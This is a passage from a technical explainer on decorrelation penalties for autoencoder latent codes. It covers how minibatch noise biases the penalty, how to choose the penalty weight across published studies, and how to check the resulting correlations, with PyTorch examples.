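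The first term is a constant, so it does not affect the gradient. The factor in the second term weakens the average push towards zero by 9% at a minibatch size of 32, which a slightly higher penalty weight can offset. The main drawback is that individual steps are noisy and often point the wrong way, so training has to average over many of them.

A covariance penalty has a worse problem. If the covariance is $c$ and the variances are $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the estimate $\hat{c}$ from a minibatch of normal values satisfies

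$$E[\hat{c}^2] = c^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2 + c^2}{N-1}$$

Here the floor depends on the variances. The network can lower it by shrinking the code, even when the dimensions are already uncorrelated.

### A model with 32 dimensions and minibatches of 32

The tropical Pacific model *LatENSO v1.0* gives its correlation penalty a weight of 0.0001. Even if its 32 dimensions were unrelated, the 992 squared correlations in a minibatch of 32 months would add up to about 992/31 = 32, which contributes 0.0032 to the loss. Real correlations would add as much again if every pair had a correlation of about 0.18 in size.

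The correlation matrix of such a minibatch cannot be the identity. The 32 centred columns lie in a 31-dimensional space, which cannot contain 32 perpendicular directions, so at least one eigenvalue is zero. The eigenvalues sum to 32, so the sum of their squares is smallest when the other 31 each equal 32/31, which gives 33.03. Subtracting the 32 ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum penalty of 1.03. This is far below the 32 expected from chance, so at this size the rank limit matters much less than the noise.

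It matters more in a smaller minibatch. *LatENSO v1.0* takes about 42,500 training steps in 2,500 passes through 522 months, or 17 steps per pass. Sixteen full minibatches cover 512 months, which suggests that the seventeenth has only ten. For those ten months, the minimum is 82 and the value expected from chance is 110. PyTorch keeps an incomplete last minibatch by default, but setting `drop_last=True` discards it.

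The developers of *LatENSO v1.0* acknowledge that the matrix is a noisy estimate. They describe the penalty as a "stochastic regularizer" whose effect accumulates over training, rather than a constraint that holds at each step, and say that they therefore measured the decorrelation after training. This is a reasonable way to treat the noise, but the measurement they report is not a measurement of correlation. It is a participation ratio:

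$$\frac{1}{\sum_d v_d^2}$$

where $v_d$ is the share of the total variance in dimension $d$. The result is 28.9 out of a possible 32, which shows that the variance is spread fairly evenly. But 32 identical copies of one dimension would score a perfect 32. The same formula applied to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix would have detected the copies, because all the variance would then be in one eigenvalue.

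Other figures in the study suggest that some correlation remained. The developers compare the dimensions with two El Niño indices that are uncorrelated with each other. Dimension 14 has correlations of −0.59 and −0.62 with them, and dimension 22 has correlations of 0.81 and 0.00. The variation that the indices explain contributes −0.59 × 0.81 = −0.48 to the correlation between the two dimensions. The variation that they don't explain can offset this by at most 0.30. After allowing for rounding, the correlation between the dimensions must be at least 0.15 in size, and it could be much larger.

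These figures do not prove that the penalty failed, because they are for anomalies (departures from the average for each calendar month), whereas the penalty acts on the full values, including the seasonal cycle. Two dimensions can have correlated anomalies but uncorrelated full values if their seasonal cycles are correlated with the opposite sign.

### Larger minibatches

The simplest remedy is a larger minibatch. Much of the experience with this comes from deep canonical correlation analysis (deep CCA), which trains two networks to produce highly correlated codes from two views of the same thing, such as an image and its caption. *On Deep Multi-View Representation Learning* (2016) explains that the deep CCA objective contains nonlinear operations on covariance matrices, so its average over minibatches differs from its value on the full data. *Stochastic Optimization for Deep CCA via Nonlinear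 Orthogonal Iterations* (2015) notes that training still works well in practice if the minibatches are large. Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells (2023), in *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA*, say the minibatch must be much larger than the number of dimensions in the code.

That rule is probably too strict for a correlation penalty. Deep CCA inverts its covariance matrices, which magnifies errors in the smallest eigenvalues, whereas the penalty only squares and adds. Even so, the table shows a clear benefit to using 256 inputs instead of 32. If memory is limited, the additional inputs can go through the encoder alone, because the penalty does not involve the decoder.

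Taken to its extreme, this approach uses all the data at every step, as in the lung study. That removes the minibatch noise, but not the uncertainty about how the dimensions correlate in other patients.

### Running averages

A running average combines the current minibatch with earlier ones. Chang, Xiang and Hospedales (2017), in *Scalable and Effective Deep CCA via Soft Decorrelation*, first standardise each dimension within the minibatch, so that its covariance matrix $C_t$ at step $t$ contains correlations. They then calculate

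$$A_t = \alpha A_{t-1} + C_t, \qquad c_t = \alpha c_{t-1} + 1, \qquad \hat{C}_t = \frac{A_t}{c_t}$$

where $A_0$ and $c_0$ are zero and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old minibatches fade. The penalty is the sum of the absolute off-diagonal values of $\hat{C}_t$.

With $\alpha = 0.9$, $c_t$ approaches 10 and the noise falls to that of an average over about 19 separate minibatches. For minibatches of 32, this lowers the average squared correlation expected by chance from 0.032 to about 0.002, provided that the encoder changes slowly. If it changes quickly, the old matrices describe codes it no longer produces. Gradients pass only through the current minibatch, which makes up a tenth of the average, so the penalty's gradient is also about a tenth as large. Unless the penalty weight is raised to compensate, adding a running average may therefore seem to make decorrelation worse.

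The evidence that running averages help is mixed. Chang and colleagues added one to DeCov, which otherwise uses only the current minibatch. This raised accuracy from 91.62% to 91.86% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 85.86% to 86.28% in matching pedestrians between cameras. Replacing squares with absolute values, without the running average, gave 91.90% and 86.01%. Making both changes gave 92.44% and 86.75%. These gains are small, and the comparison doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

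The same researchers also trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, whose code had one part for the digit's identity and another for writing style. Without a decorrelation penalty, a simple classifier could identify 43.4% of digits from the style part alone. DeCov reduced this to 15.4% and the researchers' own penalty to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Chang and colleagues credit the running average, but their penalty also uses absolute values, and they did not test the two changes separately on this task.

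Kumar and colleagues tried a running estimate for the covariance penalty in their variational autoencoder and saw no significant improvement over using the current minibatch, though they give no figures. A running average is worth trying when larger minibatches don't fit in memory, but there is little reason to expect a large gain.

### Multiplying covariances from two minibatches

The upward bias comes from multiplying an estimate by itself, because the error in one factor is then also the error in the other. Chapman and colleagues avoid this by drawing two independent minibatches at each step. If $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{c}'$ are the two estimates of the same covariance, their errors are unrelated and

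$$E[\hat{c}\,\hat{c}'] = E[\hat{c}]\,E[\hat{c}'] = c^2$$

In PyTorch, the corresponding covariance penalty is:

```python
def covariance(z):
    a = z - z.mean(dim=0)
    return a.T @ a / (len(z) - 1)

def two_batch_penalty(z1, z2):
    product = covariance(z1) * covariance(z2)    # entry by entry
    return product.sum() - product.trace()       # leave out the diagonal
```

The result can be negative at a single step, when a covariance has opposite signs in the two minibatches. This is harmless because the average over many steps cannot be negative. Using correlations instead of covariances leaves a slight bias, since dividing by estimated standard deviations is also nonlinear, but the average is still zero for independent dimensions.

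Splitting a minibatch of 32 into two halves of 16 removes the bias but makes the penalty for a pair of unrelated dimensions vary about one and a half times as much from step to step. Chapman and colleagues report that their method reaches higher correlations than earlier forms of deep CCA and works with smaller minibatches. Their whole objective is different, however, so this comparison does not directly test the use of two minibatches.

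The method helps little with a correlation penalty, because most of the bias is a constant. It is more useful with a covariance penalty, where noise and real covariances both create pressure to shrink the code. The method removes only the pressure from noise.

### Time series

All these calculations assume that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of measurements over time. If the Pacific is unusually warm this month, it will probably be warm next month too. Two unrelated series that both change slowly can rise or fall together for long stretches by chance.

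For two independent series in which each value depends on the previous one, with correlations of $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ between neighbouring values, a long record of $N$ values is worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\phi_1\phi_2}{1+\phi_1\phi_2}$$

independent ones. If both correlations are 0.9, then 522 months are worth about 55. The typical chance correlation over the whole record is then 0.14, rather than the 0.04 that 522 independent months would give.

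Minibatches should contain months drawn at random from the whole record. A run of 32 consecutive months may cover less than one El Niño cycle, so the penalty would mostly respond to how the dimensions drifted during those months. Random draws solve this problem, but no choice of minibatch can show whether a correlation found across the 43-year record would persist over the next 43 years.

*LatENSO v1.0* estimates the uncertainty in its forecast tests by resampling whole years instead of single forecasts. It repeats the main comparisons with blocks of two, three and four years because El Niño events cross calendar years. One improvement in forecasting skill looked clear with one-year blocks but not with longer ones. The same resampling would give an uncertainty range for the correlation between two latent dimensions.

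Two dimensions that follow the same yearly wave have a correlation of 1 if they peak together and 0 if they peak three months apart, so a penalty on values that include the seasonal cycle may mostly change when the dimensions peak. If people will interpret the anomalies, it makes more sense to subtract each calendar month's average from the codes before calculating the correlations.

### Computing cost

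Calculating the correlation matrix for $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions takes about $nd^2$ multiplications, and the matrix has $d^2$ entries. With 32 inputs and 32 dimensions, that is about 33,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with running the network. At 8,192 dimensions, the matrix has 67 million entries and takes 268 megabytes in single precision. At 65,536 dimensions, it would take 17 gigabytes.

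Methods that enforce exact decorrelation need more computation because they also invert or decompose the matrix at every step, which adds work that grows with $d^3$. Chang and colleagues found that training with their penalty was twice as fast as with an exact method at 50 dimensions and five times as fast at 100.

*Learning Decorrelated Representations Efficiently Using Fast Fourier Transform* (Shigeto, Shimbo and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation for very wide codes to about $nd\log d$ operations. The method penalises $d-1$ sums of correlations instead of all $d(d-1)$ correlations, and the Fourier transform gives these sums without calculating the matrix. Positive and negative correlations can cancel within a sum, so the method shuffles the dimensions for every minibatch to change which correlations are added together. At 8,192 dimensions, training ran 1.2 times as fast as Barlow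 Twins with a large image network and 2.2 times as fast with a small one. The method is unnecessary for the few dozen dimensions that a person might try to name, because the full matrix is then quick to calculate.

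## Choosing the weight: what decorrelation costs in reconstruction and performance

The penalty weight determines how much reconstruction error can rise in exchange for lower correlation. Let $w$ be the number that multiplies each squared off-diagonal correlation in the loss. Every pair of dimensions appears twice, so removing a correlation of size $r$ between two dimensions lowers the penalty by $2wr^2$. The total loss falls as long as the reconstruction error rises by less than that amount.

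### Why published weights cannot be copied

Schwarz and colleagues divide the penalty by the square of the number of dimensions. Three other papers leave it undivided: the lung study, *LatENSO v1.0*, and Oriou, Krah and Koellermeier's (2025) *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss*, which presents an autoencoder that estimates how many dimensions a dataset needs. The table converts the weights in these three papers to weights per ordered pair.

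| Study | Published weight | Latent dimensions | Weight per ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung study | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Schwarz and colleagues, flow past two plates | 0.01 | 2 | 0.0025 |
| Schwarz and colleagues, same flow | 0.01 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Schwarz and colleagues, loads on an aircraft | 0.001 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| *LatENSO v1.0* | 0.0001 | 32 | 0.0001 |
| Oriou and colleagues | 0.001 | 8 | 0.001 |

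Even the converted weights are not comparable, because the reconstruction errors differ in scale. The lung study has by far the largest weight of the three, 30,000 times that of the aircraft study, but the weakest penalty relative to its reconstruction error. A correlation of 0.1 between two dimensions adds 0.006 to its loss, which is 1.5% of that error, 0.41. In the aircraft study, the same correlation adds 0.0000002, which is 8% of the error of an autoencoder without the penalty. For Oriou and colleagues, it adds 0.00002, about twice the final error on one of their test datasets.

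Multiplying all the inputs by 10 makes the squared error 100 times larger but need not change the correlations, so the weight must also be 100 times larger to keep the same balance. Standardising the inputs to unit variance removes most of this problem, but not all of it, because the error is then the share of the variance that the decoder fails to reproduce. *LatENSO v1.0*, for example, standardises each climate field with one mean and one standard deviation for all months and places, so part of the variance is the permanent difference between places such as the warm western and cooler eastern Pacific. The decoder can reproduce that difference from a fixed background pattern without using the code.

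### Flow past two plates

Schwarz and colleagues systematically varied the weight using a simulated periodic flow past two flat plates perpendicular to the stream. They used 1,000 snapshots of the horizontal and vertical velocity on a 300 by 88 grid, the first 900 for training and the last 100 for validation. Two latent dimensions are enough to describe this flow accurately.

They compared their uncorrelated autoencoder with the orthogonal autoencoder and with a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder in which a weight β multiplies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence measures how far the distribution of the code for each input is from independent standard normal variables. They trained each model five times with each of the weights 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

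The β-VAE failed to learn at the three largest weights, where its reconstruction error stayed at its starting level. At 0.001 its average error was about a hundred times smaller, and it fell further at 0.0001. The other two models learned at every weight, and the uncorrelated autoencoder always had a lower average error than the orthogonal one. The uncorrelated autoencoder also had the lowest average correlation of the three models at the four largest weights. It had the second lowest at the two smallest, behind the β-VAE at 0.0001 and the orthogonal autoencoder at 0.00001.

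The five runs at each weight gave similar reconstruction errors but noticeably different correlations, especially for the orthogonal autoencoder. The correlation from a single run can therefore be misleading, even when the error is representative.

Training the β-VAE took 176 seconds, slightly less than either of the other two. Decoding took nearly the same time for all three, because they share a decoder design.

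A weight of 0.01 has a different strength in each of the three penalties, so the β-VAE's failure at that value does not in itself count against it. Schwarz and colleagues answer that rescaling β would shift its usable range without widening it. A narrow range also makes sense, because a large β pushes the model towards a useless code. When the KL divergence is zero, every input has the same code distribution, so the decoder receives only noise. A large weight on a correlation penalty does not have this effect, because that penalty can be zero while the code still contains everything the decoder needs.

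The flow is an easy test, though. Over each cycle, the two dimensions trace a loop, much like the sine and cosine of an angle, which are uncorrelated over a full turn. Decorrelation barely worsens reconstruction or performance when the data already have a good uncorrelated description. The validation error is also of limited use here, because the flow repeats and its last 100 snapshots closely resemble earlier ones.

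### Ten dimensions where two are enough

Schwarz and colleagues then gave the models ten dimensions for the same flow and measured how much each one varied. In the uncorrelated autoencoder, weights of 1 and 0.1 left two dimensions with clearly larger standard deviations than the rest, while a weight of 0.01 left four. The result with two active dimensions held over several training runs and with a weight of 10.

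To check that the other dimensions were inactive, the researchers changed one dimension at a time and decoded the result. With a weight of 0.1, the most active dimension shifted the flow pattern vertically and the second shifted it horizontally. Changing the third or fourth over its whole observed range barely changed the picture. This check is necessary because a small standard deviation proves little by itself, since the decoder could multiply a small dimension by a large factor.

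Their explanation is that the penalty holds each dimension close to its mean, less strongly when the weight is small. But, as shown earlier, shrinking a dimension does not change its correlations.

A more likely explanation is that the penalty leaves the surplus dimensions with nothing useful to encode. Without a penalty, minimising the reconstruction error pushes all ten dimensions towards the same few useful patterns, so several grow into partial copies. With the penalty, such copies increase the loss. Once two dimensions describe the flow, a third that is uncorrelated with both can do little to reduce the reconstruction error, so nothing in the loss makes it grow. This also fits the effect of the weight. With ten dimensions, a published weight of 0.01 is 0.0001 per ordered pair, 25 times less than in the test with two dimensions, so partial copies again add little to the loss.

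One could test this by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before it reaches the decoder. If the penalty works by shrinking dimensions, all ten should then become active. If the surplus dimensions have no information left to encode, the decoder should still ignore eight of the ten.

The orthogonal autoencoder provides indirect support. Its penalty also requires every dimension to have the same length, so none can become inactive. The standard deviations of its dimensions were much closer together, and two of the three most active dimensions caused nearly the same horizontal shift.

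Whether decorrelation leaves dimensions unused depends on what else the loss contains. Under a variance floor, every dimension has to vary, and a covariance penalty then spreads the code over as many directions as possible. In the uncorrelated autoencoder, which has no such floor, the penalty had the opposite effect. *Weight-Space Physics* (2026), which builds networks for simulations in particle physics, uses the VICReg loss with weights of 25 for matching paired codes, 25 for the variance floor and 1 for the covariance penalty. Its main experiments set the covariance weight to zero so that the code can concentrate on fewer dimensions.

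If the main goal is to find the right number of dimensions, Oriou and colleagues have a more direct method. They multiply each dimension by a trainable weight and add a separate penalty that pushes these weights to zero one at a time. They then compare the reconstruction error at each number of remaining dimensions. On artificial data with four independent coefficients, the error was 0.0013 with three dimensions and 0.0000097 with four, and a fifth brought almost no improvement.

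### Loads on an aircraft landing on water

The second dataset of Schwarz and colleagues is harder. It contains the simulated pressure on an airliner's fuselage during an emergency landing on water, with 323 landings for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The models had ten latent dimensions, and this time the researchers also trained an ordinary autoencoder without a penalty.

They measured correlation with the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when all dimensions are uncorrelated and 0 when one is an exact linear combination of others. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.014, about what ten dimensions would score if every pair had a correlation of 0.48. The uncorrelated autoencoder scored close to 1 at every weight except the two smallest, 0.000001 and 0.0000001, where it scored close to 0. Larger weights generally increased the reconstruction error, but the uncorrelated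 autoencoder still had the lowest error of the three penalised models.

The penalty became effective between weights of 0.000001 and 0.00001, roughly where it could outweigh the reconstruction error. The ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error was 0.00000253. At the lower weight, even ten identical dimensions would add only 0.0000009 to the loss, about a third of that error, while at the higher weight they would add more than three times the error.

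Schwarz and colleagues trained a second network to forecast the loads from the codes of earlier time steps, and its forecasts were less accurate with the decorrelated autoencoders. The average error was 0.020 with the ordinary autoencoder, 0.022 with the uncorrelated one and 0.027 with the orthogonal one. For the β-VAE it was 0.020 with the mean code and 0.027 with the sampled code. These are averages over five trained versions and 30 test landings. The paper doesn't report how much the versions varied, so a difference of 0.002 may be partly chance, but there is no sign that uncorrelated codes made forecasting easier.

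The codes did have some meaning. In the uncorrelated autoencoder, the most active dimension corresponded to the late phase of a landing and the second most active to earlier phases. Setting the first to zero spoiled the reconstruction of a late time step but not of an earlier one, and setting the second to zero did the reverse. This is better evidence than pictures alone, because it tests a prediction about what changing a dimension will do. But the researchers did not repeat the test on the ordinary autoencoder, so the result does not show that the penalty was responsible.

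### DIP-VAE and the SAP score

In 2017, Kumar and colleagues compared reconstruction error with a direct measure of disentanglement, the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score. It requires data with known factors. For each factor and each dimension of the mean code, one calculates how well the dimension alone predicts the factor. For a numerical factor this is the squared correlation between the two. For a category it is the accuracy of a classifier that applies one or more thresholds to the dimension, with each category counted equally. The score for a factor is the gap between its best and second-best dimension, and the SAP score is the average gap over all factors:

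$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(S_{(1)j} - S_{(2)j}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of factors and $S_{(1)j}$ and $S_{(2)j}$ are the two highest prediction scores for factor $j$. If size has a squared correlation of 0.8 with one dimension and 0.3 with the next best, it contributes 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues point out that one dimension can capture several factors even when the score is high. When the score is used to judge a decorrelation penalty, some of the improvement may also come simply from removing near copies of a dimension. If the dimensions are exactly uncorrelated, their squared correlations with any one factor add up to at most 1, so a best dimension with a squared correlation of 0.9 guarantees a gap of at least 0.8 to the second best. If the dimensions can be correlated, two near copies may both reach 0.9, which leaves a gap close to zero.

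They report scores for two datasets and judge a third, silhouettes of chairs, by eye. 2D Shapes contains drawings of a square, an oval and a heart in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as hair colour. The table gives their results, with the weight on the covariances, or β, in brackets. By definition, scores cannot exceed 1, so the figures for CelebA are presumably percentages.

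| Method | 2D Shapes: SAP | 2D Shapes: error per pixel | CelebA: SAP (%) | CelebA: error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.042 | 0.0017 | 0.35 | 0.0876 |
| β-VAE, low β (4; 4) | 0.081 | 0.0032 | 0.48 | 0.0937 |
| β-VAE, high β (60; 32) | 0.550 | 0.0113 | 3.72 | 0.1572 |
| DIP-VAE-I (10; 2) | 0.189 | 0.0018 | 3.69 | 0.0904 |
| DIP-VAE-II, low weight (5; 1) | 0.219 | 0.0023 | 2.94 | 0.0884 |
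| DIP-VAE-II, high weight (500; 80) | 0.525 | 0.0079 | 3.93 | 0.1477 |

A moderate penalty improved the score with little increase in reconstruction error. On CelebA, DIP-VAE-I almost matched the high-β model's score with an error only 3% above the ordinary VAE's, compared with 79% for the high-β model. On 2D Shapes, DIP-VAE-I raised the score more than fourfold while increasing the error by 6%. DIP-VAE-II reached a higher score there, 0.525, but only with an error more than four times the ordinary VAE's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their objective creates no conflict between disentanglement and a good fit to the data, but their own table supports this only for moderate weights, not for high ones.

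They also tested whether the mean code was still useful for recognising attributes in CelebA. With DIP-VAE-I, a simple classifier identified blond hair with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary VAE and 87.2% for a β-VAE with β = 8. DIP-VAE-I was slightly worse than the ordinary VAE on two of the twelve attributes they list, the absence of a beard and a slightly open mouth.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The table has one figure per setting, and the large comparison by Locatello and colleagues later showed how much such scores depend on the random seed. On 2D Shapes, DIP-VAE-II also penalised third-order moments, so its score there is not due to decorrelation alone. The CelebA scores are all low. Even at the highest score, the most accurate dimension for an attribute was on average only about four percentage points more accurate than the next.

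### When stronger decorrelation lowers task performance

Task performance can matter more than reconstruction error. In *Learning to Be Different*, Laprevotte, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how a decorrelation penalty affects robots' task success rates. They did not penalise latent codes. Diffusion policies control their robots, starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step to produce a sequence of movements. Several components each predict the noise, and the policy uses a weighted sum of their predictions. Without a penalty, the components can become near copies. With four components and no penalty, the average cosine similarity between their predictions was 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

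The penalty compares the sizes of the predictions. If $e_i$ is the prediction of component $i$ and $q_i = |e_i| / \lVert e_i \rVert$ contains its absolute values scaled to length one, the penalty is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(q_i^\top q_j\right)^2$$

where $K$ is now the number of components. Because of the absolute values, the penalty is zero only if no two components contribute to the same movement at the same moment. This is much stricter than zero correlation, where positive and negative products can cancel.

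Laprevotte and colleagues trained policies on 25 simulated household tasks and tested each setting in three sets of 500 attempts. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with standard errors of at most 1.1 percentage points.

| Weight $\lambda$ | 3 components | 4 components | 5 components | 8 components | 12 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
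| 0.0003 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.001 | 6.7 | 16.2 | 12.5 | 18.0 | 17.8 |
| 0.003 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 16.8 |

A larger weight always made the components more distinct, as measured by the effective rank, which ranges from 1 when all components are copies to $K$ when all contribute separately. But with the largest weight, success was below the unpenalised baseline for four of the five numbers of components tested, and with four components it fell by more than two thirds. The researchers attribute this to the coupling between a robot's movements, which means that an accurate prediction sometimes needs several components to contribute to the same movement.

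The exception with 12 components may arise because the penalty is averaged over pairs of components. There are 66 pairs with 12 components but only 3 with three, so a weight of 0.01 penalises each pair 1/22 as strongly with 12 components as with three.

For every number of components, at least one weight beat the baseline, but this comparison is somewhat generous because it picks the best of four weights on the same attempts used to measure success. With four components the gain was 0.6 points, which is within the noise. The gain was clearer in a separate test on longer tasks. With eight components, the share of attempts that completed both parts of a task rose from 21.7% to 35.3% at a weight of 0.003, then fell to 20.3% at 0.01.

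Moderate decorrelation also produced components with recognisable roles. In one policy, one component controlled nearly all the movement of the robot's base and another controlled nearly all the movement of its gripper. But the penalty directly favours a division of movements that already have names. A correlation penalty on latent dimensions has no such named coordinates to divide, so we can infer little from this result about whether those dimensions would become readable.

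In other models too, lower correlation does not guarantee better performance. *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning* (2026) compares three decorrelation losses for an image classifier. All three lowered the average size of the correlations from 0.197 to between 0.042 and 0.049, but the accuracies were 93.5%, 88.7% and 87.3%, compared with 88.2% without any penalty. The correlations come from a single training run, so the small differences between them mean little, but similar correlations can clearly go with quite different accuracies. In *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026), by contrast, removing the correlation penalty significantly lowered performance. That model learns to predict how a scene will change using a code of ones and zeros, with no reconstruction error to keep information in the code.

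### A procedure for choosing the weight

Since no published weight can simply be reused, the practical approach is to train with a range of weights and compare the results. The first step is to train without the penalty and record the reconstruction error $e_0$ on held-out data. A code with $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)$ ordered pairs, so a useful reference weight is

$$w_0 = \frac{e_0}{d(d-1)}$$

At this weight, a code whose dimensions were all copies of one another would add $e_0$ to the loss. For the aircraft loads, $w_0$ is 0.000000028, or 0.0000028 in the formula of Schwarz and colleagues. This is between the largest weight that did not decorrelate their code and the smallest that did. $w_0$ is therefore a sensible place to start a grid search, though one dataset is not enough to make it a rule.

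The weights should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because the useful range can cover several powers of ten:

```python
def weight_grid(e0, d):
    w0 = e0 / (d * (d - 1))
    return [0.0] + [w0 * 10 ** k for k in range(-1, 4)]
```

These weights are for a loss that sums the squared correlations over ordered pairs, like the PyTorch function given earlier. The grid should include zero as a baseline, which the two-plate experiments lacked. Each weight needs several random seeds, and five is reasonable if training takes little compute.

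The next step is to plot held-out reconstruction error against held-out correlation, with one point for each trained model. A convenient measure of correlation is the root mean square of the off-diagonal correlations. It should be calculated over the whole held-out set at once, because averaging over minibatches would add the chance correlations described in the previous section. Even then, with only 44 patients, as in the lung study's test set, unrelated dimensions have a typical correlation of 0.15, so differences below that level are mostly noise. For measurements over time, the held-out data should come from a separate period or separate simulations, not from moments scattered among the training data.

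The plot often has a bend, beyond which further decorrelation raises the error much more. For example, increasing the weight step by step might lower the correlation from 0.40 to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.04, while the error rises from 0.100 to 0.101, 0.104 and 0.130. The bend is at the third point, because the last step barely lowers the correlation but raises the error by a quarter. A second, finer grid around the bend, with steps of a factor of two or three, is worthwhile only if results differ more between weights than between seeds. If several weights give similar results, the smallest is the safest choice because it interferes least with the reconstruction.

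If the error rises as soon as the correlation starts to fall, there may be no good weight. It may be impossible to describe the data accurately in so few uncorrelated dimensions. More dimensions could help, or the underlying factors may themselves be correlated.

If the codes will also be used for a task such as forecasting or regression, a second plot should show performance on that task. This matters because the robot policies with the most distinct components were among the worst. The chosen weight should also be tested on data that was not used to select it.

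Warm-up means starting the weight at zero and raising it gradually, so that the network first learns to reconstruct its inputs. People use it with VAEs to keep the decoder from ignoring the code early in training. Schwarz and colleagues tried it with the β-VAE over the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data, and the results hardly changed. They did not use it with the correlation penalty, where the reconstruction error never got stuck, but suggest that it could help on more complex problems. Warm-up is therefore best kept for cases where the error stays near its starting level or differs greatly between seeds. The correlations need time to settle after the weight reaches its final value.

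Laprevotte and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight during training to reach a chosen effective rank. The weight could also be adjusted to reach a target correlation, which would avoid having to convert weights. But someone still has to choose the target, and Laprevotte and colleagues' results show that the most decorrelated setting is often not the best.

The curve does not show whether the dimensions have become more meaningful. On 2D Shapes, DIP-VAE-I penalised the covariances of the mean code directly and had almost the lowest reconstruction error of the six models, so it would look excellent on such a plot. Yet its SAP score was about a third of the high-β model's. When Kumar and colleagues changed one dimension at a time, they also judged the high-β model better disentangled, although its pictures were hazy blobs.

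## Checking that the dimensions were decorrelated, and what a low correlation can hide

The latent code can still have several faults when the correlation penalty is close to zero at the end of training, and finding them takes separate checks.

### The correlation matrix on held-out data

The natural starting point is the correlation matrix of the codes for all held-out inputs together:

```python
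def correlation_summary(z):                  # codes of the held-out inputs
    R = torch.corrcoef(z.T)
    off_diagonal = R[~torch.eye(len(R), dtype=torch.bool)]
    rms = (off_diagonal ** 2).mean().sqrt()
    return R, rms, off_diagonal.abs().max()
```

If these correlations are clearly higher than those on the training data, the decorrelation does not carry over to new inputs. This is a risk with small datasets. In the lung study, Behrens and colleagues trained an encoder with about 6,000 weights on data from 173 patients.

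The function also returns the largest correlation, because an average can hide a single strongly correlated pair. In one flow regime, the correlation matrix of *VIVALDy* (2025), a model of flow-induced vibrations, is nearly diagonal except for one pair of dimensions at −0.66. The paper takes the matrix as a sign of largely independent features and explains the exception as two patterns in opposite phase. But each of the two dimensions accounts for 44% of the other's variance, so they should be interpreted together. If a ten-dimensional code had one such pair and no other correlations, its root-mean-square correlation would be only 0.10.

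### The determinant of the matrix

Studies of fluid flow often reduce the matrix to its determinant, as Schwarz and colleagues did for the aircraft loads. For two dimensions, the determinant is $1 - r^2$. In general, it is the squared volume of a box whose edges are the centred columns of the code, each scaled to length one.

The determinant of the correlation matrix can reveal redundancy that is spread over many pairs of dimensions. If a tenth dimension is the sum of nine uncorrelated ones with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is only 0.33, but the determinant is zero because the nine determine the tenth exactly.

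Its weakness is that it depends heavily on the size of the code. If all $d$ dimensions have the same correlation $r$ with one another, then

$$\det R = (1-r)^{d-1}\,\bigl(1 + (d-1)\,r\bigr)$$

With every correlation at 0.1, this is about 0.74 for 10 dimensions and 0.03 for 50. The value doesn't show where the correlation is, either. Ten dimensions also score 0.74 if one pair has a correlation of 0.51 and all the others are uncorrelated. Small samples lower the determinant further. For unrelated, normally distributed dimensions and $N$ inputs, its expected value is

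$$E[\det R] = \prod_{k=1}^{d-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N-1}\right)$$

which is only 0.13 for 20 dimensions and 100 inputs.

A determinant that falls as the code grows is therefore weak evidence of rising correlation. *A Critical Assessment of Pattern Comparisons Between POD and Autoencoders* (2025), a study of blood flow in the heart, reports that a measure of orthogonality fell from 0.87 to 0.73 in one type of model as the number of latent dimensions increased. The paper concludes that the additional dimensions reinforce structures the model already captured. That may be right, but if the measure behaves like a determinant, the code's larger size alone could explain the fall. If every correlation is 0.1, going from six dimensions to ten lowers the determinant from 0.89 to 0.74. Determinants are comparable only between codes of the same size, calculated from the same number of inputs. The root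 mean square correlation is better for other comparisons.

### Inactive dimensions

A correlation matrix gives equal weight to dimensions that the decoder uses and dimensions that it does not use. Suppose only two of ten dimensions affect the output and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, while the other eight contain unrelated noise. The root mean square correlation across all pairs is 0.12, which looks acceptable even though the only two dimensions worth interpreting are strongly correlated.

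A low standard deviation is a first sign that a dimension is inactive, but there is no agreed threshold. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) counts a dimension as active if its variance in the mean code is above 0.01. Locatello and colleagues exclude dimensions with a variance below 0.05 from one of their scores. Schwarz and colleagues normalised the code and removed dimensions during training using a standard deviation threshold of 0.07. Such thresholds make sense for a VAE, whose loss roughly fixes the scale of the code, but not for a correlation penalty, which leaves the scale free.

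A dimension's KL divergence can also be a misleading measure of how much it affects the output. Schwarz and colleagues trained a β-VAE with ten latent dimensions. The dimension with the second-highest divergence had the lowest standard deviation, and changing it barely altered the decoded flow.

It is safer to measure the effect on the output directly, by replacing one dimension at a time with its mean and recording how much the reconstruction error rises:

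```python
def effect_on_output(x, encoder, decoder):
    z = encoder(x)
    error = ((x - decoder(z)) ** 2).mean()
    effects = []
    for k in range(z.shape[1]):
        changed = z.clone()
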